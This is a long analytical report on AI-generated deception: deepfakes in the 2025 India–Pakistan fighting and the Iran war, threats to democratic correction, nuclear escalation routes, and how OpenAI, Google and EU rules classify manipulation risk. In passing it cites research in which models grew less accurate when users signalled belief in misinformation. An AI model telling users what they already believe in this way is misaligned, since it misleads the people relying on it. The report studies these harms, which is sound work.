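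There is even less evidence on how general trust changes over time. Campante and colleagues surveyed a smaller, different sample in February 2026 and found no significant effect of the AI quiz on either concern or trust. The rise in concern had not persisted at anywhere near its original size. The trust result is weaker evidence of recovery, because the original fall was too small for this survey to detect reliably. The respondents were also not typical of the German public, since their average trust score for Süddeutsche Zeitung was 2.997 out of 3.

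### What would weaken correction itself

All these experiments took place in countries with working newspapers, fact-checkers and courts. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues), a March 2026 working draft led by a University of Toronto group, examines how AI could damage such institutions. It treats government as a three-stage loop. Citizens send in votes, complaints and evidence (input), institutions turn these into decisions (processing), and the public learns what was decided and why, so that it can object (feedback). An error gets corrected only if information passes through all three stages.

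The draft describes seven threats to this loop, and some bear on correction much more directly than others.

| Threat | What would happen | Effect on correction |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People who rely on a few similar models come to frame issues alike | Shared biases are harder to notice, because they arise in private chats |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember and please their users harden existing views | People revise false beliefs less often |
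| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written comments and appeals swamp officials | Genuine complaints wait longer |
| Epistemic flood | Producing plausible content becomes far cheaper than checking it | Corrections arrive too late |
| Unauditable authority | Institutions rely on AI decisions that nobody can reconstruct | Mistakes are harder to prove |
| Normative centralisation | Governments adopt AI developers' values along with their models | Mostly indirect |
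| Power concentration | States and companies need citizens' work and cooperation less | Institutions have less reason to respond |

A flood of false content is the most direct threat to public trust. Correcting a fake recording takes more work than making one, because someone must find the copies and variants, trace their origin, write a rebuttal and get it to the people who saw the fake. In January 2024 a robocall with a synthetic Joe Biden voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire, and tracing it took an investigation across several states.

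A growing number of fakes could do little harm until fact-checkers can't keep up, and then a great deal. For example, a team that can check 50 claims a day has no trouble with 40, but if 60 arrive, its backlog grows by 10 a day. After a month, a new claim waits six days for an answer, which might come after an election. But fact-checkers can ignore fakes that nobody is watching, so their workload depends on how many reach a large audience. The sceptics' evidence on exposure suggests that this number grows much more slowly than the number produced.

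Belief reinforcement works on individuals. A fact-check may be less likely to persuade someone whose assistant has supported a false belief through months of friendly conversation than someone who read it in one newspaper article. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say this would become a problem for society only if assistants remembered their users and replaced sources that used to expose people to disagreement, and if companies profited more from keeping users than from correcting them. Unauditable authority makes decisions harder to challenge. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a benefit and nobody can reconstruct why, that person has little basis for an appeal.

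The draft describes mechanisms and examples but does not measure whether any institution has lost the ability to correct errors. Its examples also show that errors can be corrected, though it takes a lot of effort. Investigators traced the robocall, and Ukraine quickly refuted a 2022 deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky calling for surrender. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose using simulations to find out how much harder a false belief becomes to correct the longer an AI has reinforced it, which implies that nobody yet knows.

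There are two replies to the argument that societies will adapt to AI unaided, as they did to the printing press. The first, which is hard to dispute, is that institutions had decades to adjust to earlier technologies and may now have only years. The second is that AI could weaken the institutions that would have to adjust. This restates the accumulative view and lacks the same evidence.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

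*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) agrees that adaptation usually takes deliberate effort. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because people took more care, but also because governments set speed limits and ran road safety campaigns. The paper divides the path to harm into five stages: an AI capability is developed, it spreads, it is used, it causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Companies and governments can intervene at the first two stages by restricting what AI can do or who can have it. This gets harder as AI becomes cheaper to build, so the paper concentrates on the last three.

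In their election example, someone uses AI to make a false video, and voters believe it, which leads to disenfranchisement or unrest. Society can try to avoid the harmful use by making election interference a crime or requiring social media users to prove they are human. If a video still appears, society can defend voters with public awareness campaigns, tools that detect AI content, and records of where the video came from. If voters are misled anyway, transparent investigations can remedy some of the damage, and in an extreme case officials can rerun the election.

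Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and do not claim that they work. The Canadian experiment suggests that awareness campaigns could make voters distrust true reports as well. Annulling and rerunning an election, as Romania did, is the most drastic remedy, and it can restore confidence only if the public accepts the reasons for it.

Taiwan offers a more encouraging case of a democracy responding quickly to a new kind of deception. In 2024, after deepfake advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media, the government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online discussion rooms. They favoured making platforms liable for such advertisements and requiring labels on unsigned ones. Parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year, according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues.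 One of their co-authors, Audrey Tang, was Taiwan's digital minister at the time and so had a stake in the result. Public trust may also not have recovered, even though the advertisements declined.

Labels and provenance records serve different purposes. Labels identify content as AI-made, but the midterm advertisements showed that makers often leave them off and viewers can miss them. The Pelosi and Buma experiment suggests that even a label everyone notices may not protect a politician's reputation.

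A provenance record is a signed history of where a file came from and how someone has edited it. It could be most useful for genuine recordings, because a politician would find it harder to dismiss a video whose history anyone could check. But a leaked recording or an old phone video may have no record. If voters came to expect one, a politician could cite its absence as proof that the recording was fake, and the liar's dividend would grow for the kind of evidence whistleblowers tend to produce.

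AI can also help correct false beliefs. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered those reasons with specific evidence, reduced their belief by about a fifth on average. The reduction had not faded two months later, unlike most of AI's effects on policy opinions.

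This is important because ordinary corrections supposedly don't reach people who believe conspiracy theories. A chatbot can also keep responding indefinitely and could answer millions of people at once, which would relieve the shortage of human fact-checkers. But the researchers had instructed their chatbot to argue against the theory. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research in which models became less accurate when users signalled that they believed misinformation. The chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests rejected claims of election fraud without special instructions, so the better products may have improved on this, though someone determined to hear agreement can choose another chatbot.

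### Trust since 2022

Americans' trust in the news media has kept falling since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but there is no sign that the decline has sped up, as it might have if AI had already done serious damage. Gallup has asked Americans since the 1970s whether they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The share with at least a fair amount of trust was 72% in 1976, 45% in 2018, 34% in 2022 and 28% in 2025. It fell by 11 points in the four years before ChatGPT and by 6 points in the three years after.

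Other countries show even less sign of an abrupt change in trust. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey of dozens of countries, the average share of people who trusted most news most of the time was 44% in 2021, during the pandemic, and 40% in each year from 2023 to 2025.

Trust in elections can fall and recover quickly. Pew Research Center found that only 21% of Donald Trump's voters thought the 2020 election had been run well, compared with 93% after Trump won in 2024. Deepfakes were far easier to make by then, but which side had won evidently mattered much more. The recovery is only partly comforting, because if voters' confidence depends on winning, the losing side will still lack it.

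These figures cannot rule out an effect of AI. Trust might have risen without it, and since AI spread almost everywhere at once, there is no similar country without AI to compare with. Social media, partisan attacks on the press and the closure of local newspapers were already reducing trust before 2022. An effect might also take more than three years to appear.

The damage researchers have measured is mostly small or short-lived. A fake damages a reputation for days, and a warning makes people somewhat more suspicious of everything. The claim that such damage is weakening the ability to recover is still an inference. The closest to a direct measurement of that ability comes from Süddeutsche Zeitung, where Campante and colleagues estimate that the subscribers who stayed would be worth €456,000 a year, which could pay for more reporting. In their model, though, only outlets that can protect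 their readers from fakes gain this way. A small local paper that cannot afford to verify images would lose readers, and its town might be left with no one checking for fakes.

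## Whether AI deception makes war more likely

Most of the measured damage from a single deepfake fades within about a week, but a military crisis can take less time than that. The fighting in May 2025 between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, lasted 87 hours. In a crisis like that one, a false belief that would do little lasting harm in an election campaign could lead to an irreversible decision.

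### Three routes from a fake to a war

Drollette (2026), in *Introduction*, an overview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes three scenarios by the security analyst Herb Lin. AI contributes to nuclear escalation in these scenarios by shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence or disrupting the signals that nuclear powers use to show their intentions. AI deception can contribute to other wars in much the same ways. A fake can anger the public so much that leaders feel unable to back down. It can mislead leaders or the intelligence staff who brief them. Fakes can also make people disbelieve a true message, such as an offer to stop fighting.

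| Route | What has to happen | Time for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Many people believe the fake, and leaders who wanted to hold back give in to them | Days |
| Misled officials | A few people believe the fake, nothing they trust contradicts it, and they act on it | Minutes to hours |
| Lost signals | The other side doubts a true message, and the sender cannot prove it in another way | Hours to days |

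A fake can put public pressure on leaders only if it reaches a large audience, which fakes rarely do in peacetime. They reach one more easily in war, because people follow the news constantly, want to hear that their side is winning, and get few reliable facts from governments with secrets to keep. Even then, the fake matters only if the leaders would otherwise have shown restraint.

Misleading officials means fooling far fewer people than misleading the public, but officials can check claims using satellites, spies and telephones. They could probably expose a fake about their own territory by calling someone there. Claims about the enemy's plans are harder to check. In June 2025, for example, Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian airfields and disabled an estimated 10 to 13 bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, notes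 that Russia then had to judge whether the West had taken part and whether Ukraine had meant to weaken Russia's nuclear forces. Ukraine reportedly had not told the United States about the raid beforehand. A forged recording of an American general approving it could have made Russia more likely to conclude, wrongly, that the West had taken part.

There can be very little time to check whether a warning is real. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer had only minutes to decide whether to believe it. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) uses this as a precedent for fakes that misrepresent a country's intentions. The comparison is loose, since no military would treat an online video as a radar reading. But a convincing video of an American president declaring war would have made the alarm harder to dismiss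 if it had appeared at the same moment.

Genuine signals can be lost to doubt even if nobody believes a fake. This is a military form of the liar's dividend, except that the doubt may harm the people who feel it. A government can get round this doubt by calling on a line the other side trusts, or by doing something hard to fake, such as withdrawing tanks in view of the enemy's satellites. The danger is therefore greatest between governments that have stopped talking to each other.

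Doubt about whether a video is real can also prevent a war. Officials who know how easy it is to forge a video may wait before acting on one, which makes false provocations less effective. But the same doubt makes peace offers less credible, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Leaders can also spread fakes knowingly. Polina Sinovets, in an article summarised by Drollette, argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in October 2022 to support the invented claim that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb". In Sinovets's account, Putin wanted to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance, and so intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro. The detection company Reality Defender recounts that after the 2024 attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall, Russian state television broadcast a deepfake in which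 a Ukrainian security official seemed to suggest that Ukraine was responsible. Leaders use such fakes to excuse their actions, not to decide on them, and a leader who wants an excuse can usually find another.

### The India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. By 1 May a deepfake of Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" if it attacked India was circulating on X. *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study by ISD, a group that tracks extremism and disinformation online, reported that one copy had 793,300 views.

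In the early hours of 7 May, India spent 25 minutes striking nine sites that it said terrorists were using. Sood writes in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) that India then told Pakistan's director of military operations that the operation was over unless Pakistan escalated. Pakistan said that the strikes had killed 31 civilians and promised to retaliate. Drone and missile attacks grew over the next three nights.

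The best-known deepfake of the conflict appeared on 8 May. It added an AI-generated voice to footage of a December 2024 press conference by Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, so that he seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. ISD found one copy with 824,800 views and another with 365,000. The Times of India, the Statesman, the Free Press Journal and the channel News18 Bangla all reported the admission as genuine that day, and later removed or rewrote their stories (Alt News, *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*). The fact-checking site BOOM published its debunking at 1.15 pm on 9 May, after Hany Farid at Berkeley had analysed the clip (Chatterjee, *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*). That was fast, but about two thirds of the 87-hour conflict had already passed.

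False reports about Karachi spread further, with less help from AI. On 8 May an account on X said the city's entire port was "in ashes", and the post reached 2 million views. ISD identified at least ten Indian news channels that reported an attack on the port. Kiren Rijiju, an Indian government minister, shared a version with a picture of a 2023 naval drill. On 9 May the port's own account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, but the port blamed the post on a hacker. The Indian navy later said it had prepared to attack Karachi but never did, according to South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center.

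The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington, examined 437 misleading posts on X and found that only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users (Khan, Raj and Khan, *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, 2025). An AI-generated picture of Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins had 9.6 million views and no note. Old or unrelated footage was still the most common kind of fake on both sides, and many accounts passed off video game clips as combat. An official Pakistani government account posted one of these clips, and ISD found that the post had 2.4 million views.

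Some people openly spread falsehoods to hurt the other side. The Jaipur Dialogues, a Hindu nationalist account with more than 460,000 followers, told readers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false", and to bury true news that harmed India. Several Indian channels falsely reported that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest and that Indian forces had taken Islamabad. Both governments also made false reports harder to correct. India temporarily blocked The Wire, an independent news site, after it published a story citing Pakistan's claim to have shot down an Indian jet. In June India confirmed that it had lost fighter jets.

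A ceasefire took effect on 10 May, but the fakes continued. Around midnight on 12 May, several Indian accounts posted near-identical claims of a nuclear radiation leak in Pakistan, and one added a forged government letter. On 15 May, Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that the Daily Telegraph had called Pakistan's air force the undisputed king of the skies. Geo Fact Check's *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* found that the newspaper had printed no such article and that the page looked AI-generated, with misspellings such as "Aur Force". Later that month, a deepfake of Trump accusing India of breaking the ceasefire drew more than 344,000 views on Facebook (Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025)). The truce held, although a fake like this could have damaged it.

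### How close the fakes came to causing escalation

The best-known warning about these events comes from Wilfred Wan, who directs the weapons of mass destruction programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Wan's January 2026 paper is about "multidomain" escalation, meaning that fighting on land, at sea and in the air now mixes with operations in space, computer networks and the media. Wan writes that AI-enabled disinformation in May 2025 "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly including a direct nuclear confrontation. The Tribune reported the warning under the headline *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* (2026).

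The claim takes up one paragraph of a paper that deals mostly with drones, satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear doctrine. Wan supports it with a press account of false reports on both countries' television and a statement by India's chief of defence staff about the resources the armed forces spent countering them. This is evidence that falsehoods were common and took up the military's time, but it does not show that they nearly caused anything, and Wan does not name a decision that a fake influenced. Wan ends the paragraph more cautiously, warning that similar efforts could "more successfully" obscure the battlefield in future, which implies limited success in 2025.

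Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, reached a calmer conclusion in a study for the Carnegie Endowment published a month later. He examined the crises between India and Pakistan since 1999 and found leaders on both sides significantly more restrained about nuclear weapons than is commonly thought. Sood writes that neither country made nuclear threats in 2025, although they fought more extensively than in other recent crises. According to The Tribune, India's army chief later gave a slightly different account, saying that Pakistan's military had not raised nuclear weapons in talks but that some of its politicians had used nuclear rhetoric.

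Wan and Sood do not directly contradict each other, because Wan describes what could have happened and Sood describes what leaders did. Sood's evidence still makes the public-pressure route look weaker. Television audiences heard that Islamabad had fallen, and both governments stopped fighting anyway. Sood points out that both sides need to be able to claim victory before they can stop, so some of the falsehoods may even have helped. Indians who watched the Chaudhry deepfake heard that they were winning, and that Pakistan wanted dialogue and "does not believe in war". But someone who believed that Indian troops held Islamabad would have found a ceasefire baffling. Senior Indian officials faced intense abuse online after accepting the ceasefire, though Sood connects the criticism with real images of Pakistani officers at the funerals of people killed in the strikes.

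Past restraint does not guarantee future restraint. Sood's study, which is about nuclear signalling and barely covers disinformation, includes a warning that the next crisis could go further. On 12 May 2025 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced a "new normal" in which India would treat terrorist attacks as acts of war and would not distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Rabia Akhtar is more pessimistic. In the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, she sees virtually no room to contain a conflict once India and Pakistan cross certain thresholds, because they are so close together and keep their forces on high alert. If she is right, a fake might need to mislead someone only very briefly.

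### Whether anyone has traced a decision to a fake

None of these accounts traces a military decision in May 2025 to a fake. Rijiju and Dar repeated falsehoods, which shows that fakes reached senior politicians, but Rijiju was not commanding the navy and Dar spoke five days after the ceasefire. The research also focuses on what people posted. Khan, Khan and colleagues tracked the falsehoods across several platforms in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, a study for Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, but did not try to measure their effect on public opinion or on cabinets.

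The report that did most to change a government's behaviour may have had nothing to do with AI. On 8 May the American vice president, JD Vance, called the war "fundamentally none of our business". Within a day the United States began urgent diplomacy, after signs of further strikes and reports that Pakistan was about to convene the body that controls its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister said on 10 May that no such meeting had taken place. The reports helped to bring in a mediator whether or not a meeting was planned, so alarming information can push a crisis towards peace even when it proves doubtful.

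Something similar happened in February 2019, when Indian and Pakistani officials each told the United States that the other side was preparing its nuclear weapons. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, later wrote that American diplomats needed "a few hours" to convince both governments that neither was preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration, and both countries had an interest in getting Washington's attention. Still, this is the closest case to the misled-officials route, and it happened without a deepfake. It also shows that a remedy requires an outsider with its own intelligence whom both sides will believe. These fears could have lasted longer if forged evidence had supported them, or if Washington had stuck to Vance's first answer.

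The public knows about the 2019 scare largely because American officials described it in their memoirs. Comparable evidence about 2025 may not appear for years, so the fact that no decision has been traced to AI deception is only weak evidence that it influenced none.

### The Iran war and the denial of real atrocities

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. That day American strikes hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. A few days later Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was real. Rigot and Alimardani (2026) observe in their Carnegie study, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, that this reversed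 the usual roles, since the Iranian state has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication.

Several sides used AI for propaganda in this war and in the twelve-day war of June 2025. Khan, Khan and colleagues report that in 2025 the Israeli state paid to promote AI-generated scenes of Europe ruined by Iran, and that an account linked to Iran's government reposted a fabricated clip of Iranian air defences hitting an Israeli jet. Other AI clips showed Iranians celebrating Israeli strikes. In 2026 synthetic videos again circulated alongside old footage and contradictory official statements.

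In June 2025 many Iranian civilians also distrusted Israeli messages telling them to leave areas that Israel was about to bomb. Rigot and Alimardani blame AI, but also both governments' records of deception, the vagueness of the messages and an internet blackout. Fake emergency alerts were circulating at the same time, so a family in Tehran had no good way of telling whether a warning was real.

These are grave harms, but they happened during wars that had already begun. The bombs fell on Minab before anyone disputed the photograph. Atrocity denial might lengthen a war by reducing the pressure on the attacker to stop, or it might slightly reduce calls for revenge among people who believe the denial. Either effect would be hard to separate from other influences on a war, and the Minab case gives no reason to think that AI deception helped start this one.

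### Experiments and war games

The most direct test of whether a deepfake can mislead military officials was a NATO exercise in late 2025. Experienced planners received detailed, verified reports that a fictional region posed no imminent threat, along with deepfake news footage that suggested otherwise. Rauschenbach writes in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* that participants repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of a single fabricated video, and at one point ordered military action because of it.

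This result would be alarming if it held up, but there are good reasons for caution. Reality Defender made the deepfakes, sells software that detects them, and published the account itself. The account doesn't give the number of participants or describe a comparison group, so we can't tell how often planners given the same reports without the video would have ordered an attack. People in an exercise may also expect something to happen, and act more readily when no one will die. The exercise supports the idea that a vivid fake can override good intelligence under time pressure, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

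Direct evidence on public support for retaliation is harder to find. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a preregistered experiment that presented material as an AI-generated video, as long text with or without AI images, or as a short text. The video had less effect than the researchers had expected. This suggests that video does not always affect people more than text, but the researchers were comparing survey formats and did not try to make anyone believe in a real attack. People who think an enemy has just bombed a school in their own city may react very differently.

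The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The shock helped turn US policy away from the idea that commanders could control nuclear escalation. But war games, like the workshops that Seger and colleagues held on invented crises, can't establish how likely escalation is, since a different group of players might have stopped before it went that far.

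### A short path with unknown odds

War is the shortest path from a single deception to a civilisation-scale loss. The accumulative view requires years of damage to many institutions, and lock-in requires AI systems that millions of people trust. But a nuclear war could start because a few people held one false belief for less than an hour, and a correction would be useless once the missiles had landed. In January 2026 the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads, of which 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American (SIPRI figures, reported in Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power*, 2026). India and Pakistan have only about 180 and 170 warheads, but a nuclear war between them could still kill tens of millions of people, and smoke from burning cities could damage harvests across the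 world.

In Ord's terms, AI deception would be a risk factor here, since the deaths would come from weapons. Today's deepfakes are good enough to raise the risk of war, so the danger does not depend on superhuman persuasion. But the shortest path from AI deception to catastrophe is not necessarily the most likely, and the historical record provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

Sood counts six crises between India and Pakistan since their nuclear tests of 1998, and none ended in nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war in each crisis were 1%, the probability of avoiding it in all six would be about 94%. If the chance were 10%, the probability would still be 53%. The record is therefore consistent with both figures. Only the most recent crisis took place when almost anyone could make a convincing deepfake.

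AI's contribution is even harder to observe. If, purely for illustration, fakes raised the chance of nuclear war in each crisis from 1% to 1.5%, they would cause an average of one extra nuclear war in every 200 crises. At the pace since 1998, 200 crises would take nearly 900 years, so counting past wars could not reveal the effect. Yet if such a war killed 20 million people, the increase would amount to 100,000 expected deaths per crisis.

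## What changes in policy if the harms are classed one way or the other

Nobody can yet measure how much AI deception raises the chance of war or collapse, but companies and governments still have to decide how to treat it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks as possible causes of severe harm. Five months later Google added harmful manipulation to its own list. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. The EU's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that could affect society as a whole.

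### The rules now in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out which dangerous capabilities each company tests for and what it will do if a model has one. The table compares them with the two European rules.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens when a model or user crosses it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None for persuasion | Nothing under the framework; usage policies and misuse investigations apply instead | Persuasion does not meet the criteria for tracking |
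| Google, April 2026 | The model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, adding to harm on a severe scale | No general release until an internal review accepts the remaining risk; tighter protection against theft | People could misuse such a model to cause large-scale harm |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Each company defines its own levels of risk | The company must reduce the risk to a level it can justify as acceptable, or not release the model | Manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers could undermine democracy and basic rights |
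| EU AI Act, Article 5, since February 2025 | Manipulation distorts someone's decisions and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | A ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Such techniques undermine people's autonomy and free choice |

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that can beat champion debaters even when it writes no faster than they do. That ability would trigger no requirements under OpenAI's framework. Google would have to check it against the manipulation threshold before releasing the model. A company that had signed the European code would have to assess the danger to the public. Article 5 would apply only if someone sold or used the chatbot for manipulation likely to do significant harm.

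### OpenAI's changing classification

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models that act autonomously. A "high" rating that remained after safeguards would have blocked a model's release, and a "critical" one would have stopped its development. To be rated critical, a model had to be able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. That is well beyond Barnes's top level, at which about half of users trust the AI. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the risks it evaluated.

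The current version tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe and not possible with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be either immediate or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI does not say which of these five criteria persuasion fails, though its wording suggests severity.

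Each of the dangers people fear from AI deception may fail a different one of OpenAI's criteria. A stolen election might kill nobody. A slow loss of trust is not immediate, and people disagree about whether it is irremediable. Lock-in would be irremediable by definition, but nobody knows how to measure how close a model is to causing it. A war that began with a deepfake would be severe and immediate, but forged evidence could have started one before 2021. OpenAI can therefore apply its criteria consistently and still leave out the accumulative view altogether, because that view concerns harms that build up before anyone can show they are permanent.

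According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion from the framework. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society had to respond but denied that this excused OpenAI from doing its part.

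Tracking a capability can force a company to pause work on a model. OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that it might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It later confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach that threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this required stronger safeguards. Under the current framework, no level of persuasive ability could force such a pause. That may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework.

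OpenAI already classes manipulation differently for its regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to satisfy the European code and a Californian law, covers harmful manipulation along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The framework also sets a far lower bar for a catastrophe, which can be a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But it describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

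A good argument for monitoring is that a test before release can show that a model is persuasive but not whether anyone will listen to it, and much of the uncertainty is about exposure. OpenAI caught the invented Iranian journalists through monitoring, though only after 15 months, and it could not have done so if the people behind them had run a model on their own computers. Monitoring is also a weak safeguard if people inside the company slant the answers, as someone at xAI did with Grok.

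### Google's threshold and the model it tested

Google's threshold applies to what a model can do "over the course of interactions" with people, which fits chatbots better than deepfake advertisements. When a model reaches it, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Reviewers may consider whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected, since releasing one more would then add little danger. This is reasonable for each release, but a careless competitor can then lower the standard for everyone.

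*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the manipulation threshold, which Google still calls exploratory. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company raised the recommended protection for models that reach the threshold, to guard against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google decided against costlier security, reasoning that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other dangers and that society can defend itself. It therefore treats manipulation as a potentially severe risk while relying on the sceptics' argument that societies cope. If the accumulative view is right that AI deception wears down society's defences, Google's reason for lighter security becomes weaker as the damage grows.

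Google's testing also shows why a single threshold is hard to set. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers instructed the AI to manipulate people on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. The AI was least effective on health, and its success on one subject did not predict success on another. King also distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. AI seems to have beaten the debaters mainly by supplying more information, so it is unclear how much of its advantage would count towards Google's threshold.

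Listing a risk does not guarantee better behaviour. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT models almost never complied, although OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, although Google had added a manipulation threshold a few months earlier. Google's threshold concerns how well a model can manipulate people, while the study tested its willingness to try, so the two do not contradict each other. But a parent worried about extremist recruiters would probably care more about the model's willingness. Google has at least kept testing for manipulation, which its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

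### What European law covers

The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It particularly emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. This description is close to what Barnes and Hadshar worry about, and it also covers the misled officials who might start a war.

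Article 5 can be applied without estimating the risk of catastrophe. It covers AI that influences people below the level of awareness or uses deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, and a separate clause protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social and economic situation. Significant harm to one person is enough, so the ban would clearly cover a companion app that manipulated lonely pensioners into handing over their savings. It probably would not cover a chatbot that secretly shifted millions of people's views on basic income by one point, because it would be hard to show significant harm to any of them. The ban is therefore better suited to grave harm to a few people than to slight harm to many, which is the kind the accumulative view is about.

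### Two attempts to survey the risks

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote with the backing of over 30 countries, sorts risks by their source rather than as short-term or long-term. It lists "influence and manipulation" under malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, with a separate entry in the same group for scams and sexual deepfakes. It puts AI's effect on people's ability to think and choose for themselves under systemic risks, because that effect can arise without anyone intending harm. The experts concluded that AI could match humans at changing beliefs in experiments, and that its use for manipulation in the real world was documented but not yet widespread. The later contests with canvassers and debaters have made the conclusion about matching humans out of date.

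This arrangement is useful for choosing remedies, since police can pursue a malicious user but cannot arrest anyone for a population's growing dependence on chatbots. A government still needs another way to decide which problem deserves more money.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks 33 risks by their likely severity, as rated by more than 1,300 experts and leaders. Misinformation and disinformation came second over the next two years and fourth over the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten. The respondents seem to regard misinformation as both a short-term and a long-term problem, and other harms from AI as mainly a long-term one.

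The fall from second to fourth does not mean that respondents expect misinformation to become less harmful. It would still fall if, for example, its average score rose from 4.8 to 5.0 on the seven-point scale but the scores for climate risks rose above it. The category also includes every kind of false information, whether or not AI is involved. Someone worried about a highly persuasive future AI could reasonably put that worry under either heading.

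A survey like this is good evidence of what influential people fear, which may affect what they fund, but poor evidence of the actual danger. Most respondents have no special knowledge of most of the 33 risks, and many will have read the same headlines. They also rate severity without estimating how likely a permanent catastrophe is.

### What each view would pay for

Few of the writers behind the four views have proposed a full programme, but their arguments point to different priorities.

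| View | Would fund | Would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| The harms are limited | Reliable news; research on what people actually see | Little beyond existing crimes, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes |
| The harms are serious now | Police, election offices and tests of products already on sale | Deceptive political deepfakes; tools that make them on request |
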